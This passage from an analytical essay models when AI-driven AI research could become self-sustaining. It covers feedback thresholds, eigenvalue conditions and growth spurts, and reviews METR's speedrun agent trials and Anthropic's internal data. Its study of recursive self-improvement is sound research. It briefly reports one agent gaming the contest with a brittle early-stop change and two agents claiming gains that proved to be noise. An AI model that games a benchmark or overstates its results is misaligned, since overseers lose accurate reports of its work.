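The table assumes that spending stays evenly split. That is plausible if AI takes over an activity and makes effort on it cheaper, so that the company gets much more effort for the same money. In the example, the price of effort on the fast-growing activity would have to fall about sevenfold a year relative to the other. If prices did not change, the fast-growing activity would take 88 percent of the budget after a year. With the pass-throughs still at one-half, the aggregate would then be about 0.54 if the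 extra effort went to the low-return activity. It would be only 0.91 if the extra effort went to the high-return one, so even a shift towards high-return work lowers the measured exponent if the company takes it too far.

The measured exponent also takes time to reach the values in the table, because those values describe a steady path and progress responds to effort with a lag. Suppose λ is 0.6 for both activities, so that β is 1.2 for the low-return activity and 0.4 for the high-return one. When effort on either activity speeds up, total effort immediately grows twice as fast but efficiency does not, so the measured exponent drops to 0.5. A year later it is about 0.66 if the low-return activity received the extra effort and 0.97 if the high-return activity did. In the second case it takes about thirteen months to return to 1.0, on the way to 1.25. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring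 research returns away from a steady path as future work.

These effects disappear once effort on the two activities grows equally fast again. The aggregate exponent then goes back to 1.0 however the company now divides its budget, because spending shares drop out of the formula when growth is equal. A one-off change in the research mix therefore changes the level of efficiency but not the long-run exponent.

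For example, suppose the company keeps total effort fixed and moves from an even split to one with 25 percent on the low-return activity and 75 percent on the high-return one. Effort on the low-return activity halves, which eventually multiplies overall efficiency by 0.5^0.25, or 0.84. Effort on the high-return activity rises by half, which multiplies it by 1.5^0.75, or 1.36. Software ends up about 14 percent more efficient than it would have been without the move. If the years used for an estimate include the move, the estimate will be too high.

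The 25/75 split is also the best one, because long-run efficiency is highest when each activity's share of spending is proportional to its pass-through times its exponent, here 0.25 to 0.75. If the company already divides its budget this way, the formula gives 1.0 no matter which activity grows faster. Extra effort on the low-return activity brings less progress, but that activity also counts for less in total effort, and the two effects exactly cancel. The swings in the table come from starting with an even split instead of the best one.

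Real budgets probably contain errors of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when a company does not spend optimally, its spending shares reflect what it believes each input is worth. Probably no company has good estimates of the exponents for its separate activities.

The aggregate changes lastingly only if Σ p_i r_i changes, because either the pass-throughs or the exponents change. If the high-return activity's pass-through rose to 0.7 and the other's fell to 0.3, the aggregate would be 1.2 and stay there, even if effort grew equally in both activities.

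### The threshold when AI does some of the research

So far, the growth of research effort has come from outside the research process. When AI does part of the research, efficiency gains themselves keep adding effort to the activities AI can do, so effort can continue to grow at different rates across activities.

The automation reach of an activity, h_i, is the percentage rise in effort on that activity when overall software efficiency rises by 1 percent, with human labour and computing power held fixed. The reach would be 1 if AI labour were the only input to the activity and grew in proportion to efficiency, as under the single-exponent law. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this case a labour explosion, because the model adds more copies of the same researcher but no smarter ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use some of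 its research to raise its own intelligence.

An activity's reach is lower when it also uses experimental compute and human staff, because neither grows when software improves. By the cost-share rule, reach equals AI labour's share of spending on the activity, multiplied by the percentage rise in effective AI labour for each 1 percent rise in efficiency. That rise is roughly 1 to 2 percent in figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect for other purposes. An activity in which AI labour makes up 30 percent of spending would therefore have a reach of 0.3 to 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the underlying estimates are out of date and combine two studies that used different tasks.

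With the reach of each activity in hand, the threshold follows from tracing one trip around the loop:

1. Overall efficiency rises by 1 percent.
2. Effort on activity i rises by h_i percent.
3. That extra effort supports a further rise of h_i r_i percent in the activity's own efficiency before its growth rate falls back to where it was.
4. Overall efficiency rises by p_i h_i r_i percent as a result.

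Adding up the last step over all activities gives the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration:

Σ p_i h_i r_i > 1

Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for two sub-algorithms when AI helps to improve only one of them. With constant pass-through, their condition reduces to p h r > 1 for the sub-algorithm that AI helps to improve. The sum over several activities extends this condition.

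If the pass-throughs sum to one, they can serve as weights, and the sum splits into two parts:

Σ p_i h_i r_i = (mean reach × mean exponent) + covariance of reach and exponent

The covariance is positive when AI reaches high-return activities more than low-return ones, and negative when it does the opposite. The table applies this to the same two activities as before.

| What AI automates | Reach, low-return activity | Reach, high-return activity | Mean reach × mean exponent | Covariance | Sum |
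|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fully | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Both by half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the high-return activity | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Only the low-return activity | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The last three rows have the same mean reach and the same mean exponent, but their sums differ by up to a factor of three. Multiplying the mean reach by the pooled exponent would give 0.5 for all three. Even the most favourable of them is below the threshold, because half of overall efficiency depends on work that AI does not speed up.

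That conclusion depends on the pass-throughs summing to one. If the two activities' gains multiplied in full, automating only the high-return activity would give an exponent of 1.5, enough for self-sustaining acceleration, while automating only the low-return activity would give 0.5. Whether gains average or multiply can therefore matter more than which activity AI takes over.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that research productivity has risen by 9 percent for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their figures imply that a 1 percent rise in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Together, these imply a current mean reach of about 0.6. In the example, the sum is then 0.6 if the reach is the same for both activities, about 0.9 if all of it falls on the high-return activity, and about 0.3 if all of it falls on the low-return one. All three are below one. The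 true values may be lower still, because the 9 percent rests on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

### The eigenvalue condition

The sum assumes that activities affect one another only by raising overall efficiency, which then supplies more AI labour. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general test. It models an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. In this model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the network's feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

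The test uses a square matrix with one row and one column for each kind of efficiency. Each entry is the percentage change in the row efficiency's absolute rate of improvement (dA_i/dt, not the percentage growth rate) when the column's efficiency rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above one. This eigenvalue is the factor by which a change grows each round, in the long run, when the matrix is applied to it repeatedly.

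For the two example activities, with λ at 0.6 for both and AI automating both fully, the matrix is:

| Speed of improvement in | 1% more low-return efficiency | 1% more high-return efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Low-return activity | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High-return activity | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each 0.3 comes from the loop. A 1 percent gain in one activity raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent, which raises effort on the other activity by 0.5 percent. That extra effort speeds up the other activity's progress by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 percent. The diagonal entries also include the effect of an activity's past progress on its own future progress, 1 − β_i, which is −0.2 for the low-return activity and 0.6 for the high-return one. Both diagonal entries are below one, so neither activity could sustain an acceleration alone. The dominant eigenvalue of the whole matrix is exactly 1, which equals the sum for this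 case.

This agreement is general. For two kinds of efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues give the eigenvalue condition in closed form. It compares the product of the two activities' shortfalls, meaning how far each diagonal entry is below one, with the product of the links between them:

(β_1 − λ_1 h_1 p_1)(β_2 − λ_2 h_2 p_2) < (λ_1 h_1 p_2)(λ_2 h_2 p_1)

Multiplying out the left side produces a term equal to the right side, so the two cancel. Dividing the remaining terms by β_1 β_2 gives 1 < p_1 h_1 r_1 + p_2 h_2 r_2, the threshold derived above. The eigenvalue can differ from the sum, but it exceeds 1 exactly when the sum does. For example, when only the high-return activity is automated, the eigenvalue is 0.9 and the sum is 0.75.

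The exponents of single activities can be misleading, as a related result shows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies research organisations that learn from one another. It divides the strength of each organisation's feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics. Every organisation can have a number below one while the network's is above one, because an advance at one organisation improves the tools of others. If we replace organisations with activities, the same calculation gives 0.25 for the low-return activity alone and 0.75 for the high-return activity alone. The network's number is their sum, 1.0. If reach were 10 percent higher on both activities, the network's number would be 1.1, while each activity's number would still be well below one.

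The eigenvalue test becomes necessary when activities help one another directly, as data work helped reinforcement learning. Suppose AI automates only the high-return activity, and each 1 percent gain there also speeds up progress in the low-return activity by 0.4 percent, with no extra effort. The dominant eigenvalue then rises from 0.9 to exactly 1, so a moderate direct link makes up for the lack of automation in the other half of the research. Nobody has measured such links between the five activities.

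Cunningham and colleagues analyse two real activities, making models more efficient to train and making them more efficient to run. More capable models help researchers find ways to run models with less compute, which supplies more AI labour for research on training. This extra loop can push the system over the threshold when the loop through training alone is too weak, though they judge that it adds little at present. They also show that if more AI labour stopped helping research on training, the efficiency of running models could keep accelerating while capability did not.

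Davidson and colleagues include a second feedback loop that the fixed-input threshold leaves out, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity (output becoming infinite in finite time) within six years. Some of that growth comes from other sectors and from reinvested output, so the result does not imply that software research alone could produce a singularity on a fixed stock of chips.

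Crossing the threshold may also mean less than such models suggest. With constant exponents, any sum above one leads to infinite efficiency in finite time, but Ord shows that this depends on the particular equation. If the speed of improvement were proportional to A log A instead of a power of A, growth would always be faster than exponential but would never reach infinity in finite time. In his analysis, infinite growth in finite time also requires the generation time (the time to go once around the feedback loop) to shrink rapidly towards zero.

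According to Burtsev, lengthening that delay leaves the threshold unchanged but limits how fast an advantage can grow beyond it. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and six months between an improvement and its return as better research, a small extra gain would take at least nineteen months to double, however much effort went into research. A faster kernel might bring a return within days, because a company can use it as soon as it passes its tests, while a new architecture has to wait for the next large training run.

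## Which research activities does AI automate first?

The thresholds in the previous section depend on automation reach, which nobody has measured for any of the five activities. Cunningham and colleagues hypothesize that AI will help most where verifying a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run on less computing power or improving its abilities, and least where verification takes many, such as designing new architectures. They reason from first principles and suggest documenting which algorithms AI-assisted research improves most.

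METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in a study of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It expects improvements in post-training, elicitation and inference to be cheap to verify, but the quality of a pre-training algorithm may stay unclear until a company has spent millions of dollars training a large model with it. Post-training may not be as cheap to verify as METR expects, because small tests of it can mislead.

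### Why cheap checking should help

Quick checking helps a company both when it trains a model and when it uses the model for research. In reinforcement learning, every attempt the model makes has to be graded. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on tasks that can be graded quickly, and that AI research offers such tasks too, because an agent can change a program, run it and see whether it improved. If a kernel task takes ten minutes to grade, one machine can grade 144 attempts a day. A new architecture can be fully evaluated only after a large training run, perhaps months later, so no company can give a model thousands of practice attempts at designing one.

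The cost of a trial also limits what the trained model can find. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour, a two-minute training run on eight chips costs about 67 cents, and $10,000 pays for 15,000 runs. If a test at frontier scale costs $1 million, the same $10,000 doesn't pay for even one. An agent whose ideas are mostly mediocre can still make progress with 15,000 runs by trying many ideas and keeping the few that work, but with one run or none, someone has to pick the good idea beforehand.

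When runs take little compute, an agent can also repeat them enough times to tell real gains from luck. Suppose the measured speed of a program varies by about 1 percent from run to run. With eight runs each of the old and new versions, a 1 percent gain is two standard errors above zero. A gain of half a percent needs 32 runs of each to reach the same threshold. Most improvements to mature software are about this small, so a researcher who can do only a few runs will often mistake noise for progress.

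Task length also affects which activities AI automates first. A common measure is the longest task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this rose from about four minutes for a Claude model in March 2024 to 12 hours for a different Claude model two years later. Designing and confirming a new architecture takes far longer than 12 hours. Frequent checks help because they turn a long task into a series of short ones. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time. Without checks, it completes ten steps without a mistake only 35 percent of the time. If it can check each step and redo any that fail, it almost always finishes, with about eleven attempts in total on average.

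### Racing against the clock

Making a program run faster is the clearest example of work whose results are easy to check, and AI has improved at it very quickly. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

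Measured in doublings, the gain rose from 1.6 to 5.7 in eleven months, compared with 2 for the human. All three figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. It warns against reading the 52-fold gain as a real training speedup, because the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The human also had only one working day, so the comparison doesn't show how far a team would get in a month.

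Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had improved code that was already in use. AlphaEvolve has language models repeatedly rewrite a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025 the company said that AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel for its Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. That is a pass-through of about 0.05, so a large kernel speedup shortened training only slightly. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the operation that relates distant words, by 32 percent.

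METR finds reports of this kind hard to interpret because developers publish the successes and outsiders can't tell how much human effort the same gain would have taken. METR therefore turned to the NanoGPT speedrun contest, where both problems are smaller.

### What a one percent gain costs in the speedrun

Contestants must train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a fixed error on a sample of web text. They may change the architecture, the training recipe and the low-level code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. Humans did nearly all of this work, although at least four records credit an AI system alongside a person.

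To find out how much work the progress took, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six of those records, mostly on ideas that failed. The six records produced a combined speedup of 9.8 percent, or one percent for every 14 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for the six records were too low, so METR raised all its estimates by 58 percent. It arrived at about 16 hours for each percent in the later part of the contest, and 1,650 hours for the whole contest. At $150 an hour, a one percent gain costs about $2,500.

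These hours are probably too few. The 16-hour figure leaves out background thinking and discussion, and one of the two contributors put his at about 500 hours over a year. It also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contestants borrowed. METR estimates that an original change takes roughly eight times as much effort per percent gained as a copied one. In the first 18 records, which mostly applied known techniques, a one percent gain cost only about $200.

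The hours of work needed for each one percent speedup hardly changed while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the research law, a constant number of hours per percent implies a β near zero, which would make the exponent for this kind of work very large. METR doubts that the number would stay constant over a wider range. The finding covers only one doubling of speed, and the hours come from two people's memories and a language model's guesses. Still, it is some evidence that returns to optimisation work that needs little compute are not already collapsing, at least on small models.

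### Six agents with $10,000 each

METR then had six AI models attempt the contest. Each started from record 78, set in March 2026, which trains the contest's model in about 86 seconds. Each had five days, 32 chips and up to $10,000 to cover its own running costs and its experiments. Afterwards, METR took every solution claimed as progress and re-ran it at least 40 times.

The gains from two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were only noise and disappeared in the re-runs. The two best models made small but real improvements of about 1.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.8) and about 1 percent (GPT-5.5). At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced an improvement of about 4 percent. The comparison is somewhat hard on the agents, because experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of their costs in most runs and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of those experiments. But METR expects that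 a better set-up would lower the cost of these gains without making them much larger.

METR expresses each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human would achieve as much as the agent. The agent achieves more than a human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizon depends heavily on the cost of each percent gained by a human, as the table shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Expenditure horizon, Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon, GPT-5.5 |
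|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The missing 500 hours suggest that human hours cost more than METR's central estimate. If so, the agents look better than they do in its headline figures. Even then, the largest horizon in the table is small compared with the roughly $250,000 that METR estimates people have put into the contest. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 have horizons of zero.

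The changes were mostly adjustments to numerical settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer reviewed the best changes and judged about 70 percent of them worth accepting, though he described the work as mostly fiddling with settings and less useful for other models. He rejected three changes, one because it had no impact and two because they were brittle. In one brittle change, Opus 4.8 gained about half a percent by stopping training as soon as the error reached the target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which saved 0.4 percent. The agent found that improvement by timing the steps of its own runs.

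METR explains the pattern with a model of apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low apples beats a human at first but then runs out, while the human keeps climbing. Running the same agent again adds little because the first run has already taken what it could reach. Newer models can reach higher apples. The gains from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept growing, though slowly, as spending rose into the thousands of dollars.

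The speedrun and Anthropic's training-code task involve the same sort of work, but the best improvement was 1.5 percent on the speedrun and 52-fold on Anthropic's task. The models differ, but the starting points probably matter more. Anthropic's code leaves plenty of room for improvement, whereas people had already improved the speedrun code 78 times, partly with AI's help. METR also can't rule out that developers train their models on the speedrun, which would inflate the agents' results. AI can take over a task early if the results are easy to check, but how much it then adds depends on how much room for improvement earlier researchers have left.

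### Easy to check, hard to solve

Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because AI still fails at some easily checked work. According to developers' reports summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat humans who had 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few of the complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own research-debugging tasks, which experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

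A repair to a broken training run is usually easy to check, since the run either works again or does not. But an agent that hasn't yet found the fault learns almost nothing from another failed attempt. In an optimisation problem, every trial returns a slightly better or worse score, which the agent can use to improve the next one. The hypothesis therefore fits the evidence better if quick feedback on partial progress matters, and not only an easy check of the final answer. Debugging is part of all five activities, so AI's weakness at it probably lowers AI's reach in each of them.

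There are counterexamples. Station, one of the AI systems credited with a speedrun record, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which no human had noticed. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. Each test in this case gave a quick and informative result, and Anthropic chose to publish the example.

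Research without a fixed score is even harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering needed to build and run the experiments, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the results as research. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at this kind of work. An automated system described by Chan and colleagues wrote a paper that passed peer review, but at a workshop, where the standard is usually lower than at a main conference.

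Anthropic reports a more successful open-ended project, in which a group of Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured success by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

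That last detail bears directly on the hypothesis because the agents did very well on a measure they could check easily, but it turned out to be an imperfect guide to what works at scale. Small tests often mislead in architecture research too.

Some ideas do carry over from small models to large ones. Muon, a method for updating a network's weights during training, originated in the speedrun, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

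### Is slower work catching up?

Several of Anthropic's internal measurements suggest that AI is moving beyond well-defined optimisation. The company sorts Claude's coding sessions by difficulty and has another copy of Claude judge whether each one succeeded without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Changes in the kind of work that staff hand over can also affect this rate, and the judge is Anthropic's own model.

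A second measurement concerns research judgement. Anthropic collected 129 cases where one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation. It showed Claude the work up to that point, asked for a next step, and had a judge compare the answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. The sample favours Claude because it includes only cases where the researcher had erred. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent.

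Better judgement by AI could weaken the hypothesis that costly verification holds it back. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work. If a model can discard most of the bad architectures without training them, each expensive trial is more likely to succeed. Researchers would still need the final large run to confirm the choice.

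Anthropic argues that automation can matter even if none of this goes very far, because breakthroughs arrive years apart and most progress between them is incremental. The speedrun results provide some support for this. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes accounted for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup achieved by then, or nearly nine-tenths of it counted in doublings. A single change, adopting a newly released attention library, gave a 30 percent improvement.

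But people had to invent those libraries and techniques before anyone could import them. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported from elsewhere and 1.6 to ideas that they invented. Breakthroughs count for more over a longer period. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone supplied 72 percent of the gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. An AI that did all the incremental work in those years would have automated most of the labour but produced less than half of the gain.

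None of these measurements covers work with slow feedback. Debugging or analyzing a failed run may be vague and difficult, but it produces evidence within hours. AI is improving at longer and less well-defined tasks in these measurements, but I wouldn't assume it will improve at the same rate at choosing an architecture that a company can judge only after months of training.

### Has the research mix already moved?

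Anthropic's most direct evidence is an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, a 2026 report for the newspaper Business Standard. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, by which time more than 90 percent had reached at least AL3. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area the index covers.

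An increase of this size in six months is hard to explain by measurement error alone, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But the total combines many kinds of task, so it would rise to 26 percent whether Claude came to lead all of the kernel and scaffolding work and none of the rest, or about a quarter of each kind of work. The covariance between reach and returns in the previous section would be quite different in the two cases. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, that would make it easier to tell the two cases apart.

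Raj reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research. These figures suggest that AI-driven research has a different mix of work from the company's research as a whole, though one week at one company is a small sample, and the split between safety and other work doesn't correspond to the five activities. The difference may arise because the research that AI doesn't drive includes large experiments, while safety research often needs a lot of time but less computing power.

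OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) grew 100-fold in six months. This figure is hard to interpret because the share must have started at 1 percent or less, but could have ended at a tenth of a percent or at nearly 100 percent. If OpenAI's total research compute grew at the 3.3-fold yearly rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for chips, the absolute amount of coding inference rose about 180-fold. The figure measures compute use, so it doesn't show which research activities the agents did. The same agents may have written kernels one day and tested architectures the next. Running them also leaves fewer chips for experiments, since a chip can't do both at the same time.

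Output figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic says that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing, and earlier research showing that people estimate such things badly.

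A newer assessment from outside the company is cited here only at second hand. The educational website Globaïa reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. It says METR found progress to be roughly twice as fast as before, and it mentions well-specified tasks in particular. That would fit the hypothesis, since an agent can check its own results on such tasks.

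The clearest shift may be in what the human staff do. Anthropic says that as its engineers merged more code, human review became a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. The effort needed to produce a change has fallen faster than the effort needed to judge it. AI is also taking over some of the checking. Anthropic looked back at past failures of its Claude website and found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

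The research mix can change without automation. The early speedrun records mostly changed the model's architecture. Contestants then moved to attention mechanisms and to running work in parallel across chips, and improvements to kernels and the optimiser became more common in later records. Two of the four records that credit an AI system were for kernel work, but METR found that those four were much like a random sample of recent human records. People had already been moving towards kernels as the easy architectural gains ran out.

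## How could the shift lower the aggregate exponent?

AI has improved fastest at work whose results it can check quickly, and there is little evidence about work that takes longer to check. If this continues, some parts of AI software will improve much faster than the rest. Further effort on a part that is already very efficient adds little to overall efficiency, so the aggregate exponent can fall even if AI speeds up the kind of research with the highest returns.

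### A model in which AI improves one part of the software

Cunningham and colleagues analyse a model with two sub-algorithms, meaning two parts of the software with separate efficiencies, A_1 and A_2. More capable AI directly speeds up research on A_2 only, and A_1 stays fixed. A gain in A_2 makes the software as a whole more efficient, which makes models more capable, which speeds up research on A_2 again. In the notation used so far, overall progress accelerates if

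(1 − β_2) + λ_2 h_2 p_2 + d ln p_2 / d ln A_2 > 1

The quantity 1 − β_2 describes diminishing returns within the activity. If ideas get harder to find, it is below one, and the percentage growth rate falls without help from AI.

The product λ_2 h_2 p_2 measures how much a 1 percent gain in AI ability, A_2, speeds up research on A_2 through its effect on overall efficiency. It can shrink as a company spends more on AI labour. In METR's speedrun test, the agents' gains roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, and Cunningham and colleagues infer that progress soon stops responding to more AI labour.

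The last term, d ln p_2 / d ln A_2, is the percentage change in pass-through when A_2 rises by 1 percent. It is zero if pass-through is constant. Under the additive-cost rule from the earlier two-stage training example, 1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2, pass-through is the improving part's share of the total cost. That share shrinks as A_2 rises, and the term equals −(1 − p_2), or minus the other part's share.

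### How a growth spurt ends

Suppose AI does all the research on the high-return activity from the earlier examples (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4), so that h = 1. With additive costs, whether progress accelerates depends on the activity's share of total cost.

| Activity's share of the cost | Diminishing returns (1 − β) | Loop through AI ability | Change in pass-through | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6 | 0.57 | −0.05 | 1.12 |
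| 87.5% | 0.6 | 0.525 | −0.125 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.90 | −0.24 |

Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, and the part that is improving takes 95 of them. The sum is 1.12, so progress accelerates. Once researchers have cut those 95 hours to 35, the part takes 87.5 percent of a 40-hour run, the sum is exactly 1, and the acceleration ends. The run can still become up to eight times shorter from there, but at a falling rate. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Someone who measured the pass-through at the start and assumed it would stay at 0.95 would get a sum of 1.17 and predict that progress would accelerate forever.

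If the improving part starts at only half of the cost, the loop never accelerates. Most single components take far less than half. The matrix-multiplication kernel that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up took about 5 percent of Gemini's training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only that much.

A growth spurt can also end because the activity reaches its ceiling, like a kernel running at its chip's top speed. The activity's own exponent then falls to zero, and the effect on the aggregate depends on how the gains combine. Kernel gains multiply with architecture gains, so the aggregate loses the kernel's contribution, but architecture work counts as much as before. If costs add instead, a part at its ceiling lowers the aggregate exponent more, because its cost stays the same while the other costs shrink, until it makes up most of the total.

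### The two-activity example with additive costs

Suppose now that the two activities with exponents of 1.5 and 0.5 have costs that add. Each starts with half of the cost and gets half of the research budget. AI makes effort on the high-return activity grow by 3 a year in logs, while effort on the low-return one grows by 1, so total effort grows by 2. Efficiency then grows by 4.5 a year in the high-return activity and by 0.5 in the low-return one. The aggregate exponent starts at 1.25, as it did with constant pass-through, and then falls.

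| Time | Fast activity's efficiency relative to the slow one's | Fast activity's pass-through | Growth in overall efficiency | Aggregate exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 2.7 | 0.27 | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| 7 months | 10 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 12 months | 55 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Limit | unlimited | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The aggregate exponent drops below 1 in the seventh week, even though neither activity has become harder to improve and AI has sped up the one with the higher returns.

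With the extra effort, the software after seven months is 2.4 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 1.7 times if effort on both activities had grown by 1 a year. The advantage peaks then, at about 42 percent, and falls to about 14 percent after two years. By then the slow activity accounts for almost all of the cost in either case.

Some of the decline would happen without AI. If effort on both activities grew by 1 a year, the high-return activity would still pull ahead, and the aggregate would fall from 1.0 towards 0.5. A tenfold lead would take about 2.3 years to build, instead of seven months with AI, so in this example AI mostly makes an existing decline faster and larger.

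The limit of 0.25 is lower than even the slow activity's own exponent because the table assumes that the budget stays evenly split. Half of the money still goes to an activity that no longer matters, and the rapid growth of effort on it still counts toward total effort. Suppose the company instead kept adjusting its budget so that each activity's share was proportional to its pass-through times its exponent, while effort on each grew as before. The aggregate exponent would then start at 1.0, be about 0.59 when the lead reached tenfold, and tend to 0.5. The table also leaves out the possibility that researchers who moved to the slow activity could speed it up.

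It also assumes that each activity is always on its steady path, with efficiency growing at r times the growth of effort. In practice, progress lags behind effort. If λ is 0.6 for both activities and effort on the fast one suddenly starts growing three times as fast, the tenfold lead would take about thirteen months to develop.

### Complements and substitutes

Additive costs are one case of a more general rule, which economists call a constant-elasticity combination:

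A = (½ A_1^ρ + ½ A_2^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily gains in one part can replace gains in the other. With ρ = −1 the elasticity is 0.5, and the formula matches the additive-cost rule up to a constant factor. As ρ approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1 and pass-through becomes constant. The ratio of the two pass-throughs, p_2/p_1, equals (A_2/A_1)^ρ. If ρ is negative, the parts are complements, and the one that improves faster loses pass-through. If ρ is positive, they are substitutes, and the faster one comes to dominate the total.

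The table keeps the growth rates and the even budget of the example and changes only the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fast activity's pass-through at a tenfold lead | Aggregate exponent at a tenfold lead | Aggregate exponent in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (costs add) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 1 (constant pass-through) | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.77 | 2.25 |

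Any elasticity below 1 leads to the same limit, though more slowly if it is close to 1. An elasticity above 1 raises the aggregate exponent instead.

Nobody has estimated this elasticity for the five activities. If anything, small-scale pre-training experiments suggest that they are substitutes. Patel and Han found that a better recipe helped less when the data was better, and the gains in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues also overlapped. If these were complements, each improvement would have increased the gain from the other. The additive rule fits better where a company can't skip either process, as with pre-training and post-training a single model. A shift in the research mix could therefore lower the exponent through some pairs of activities but not others.

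### Baumol's disease in research

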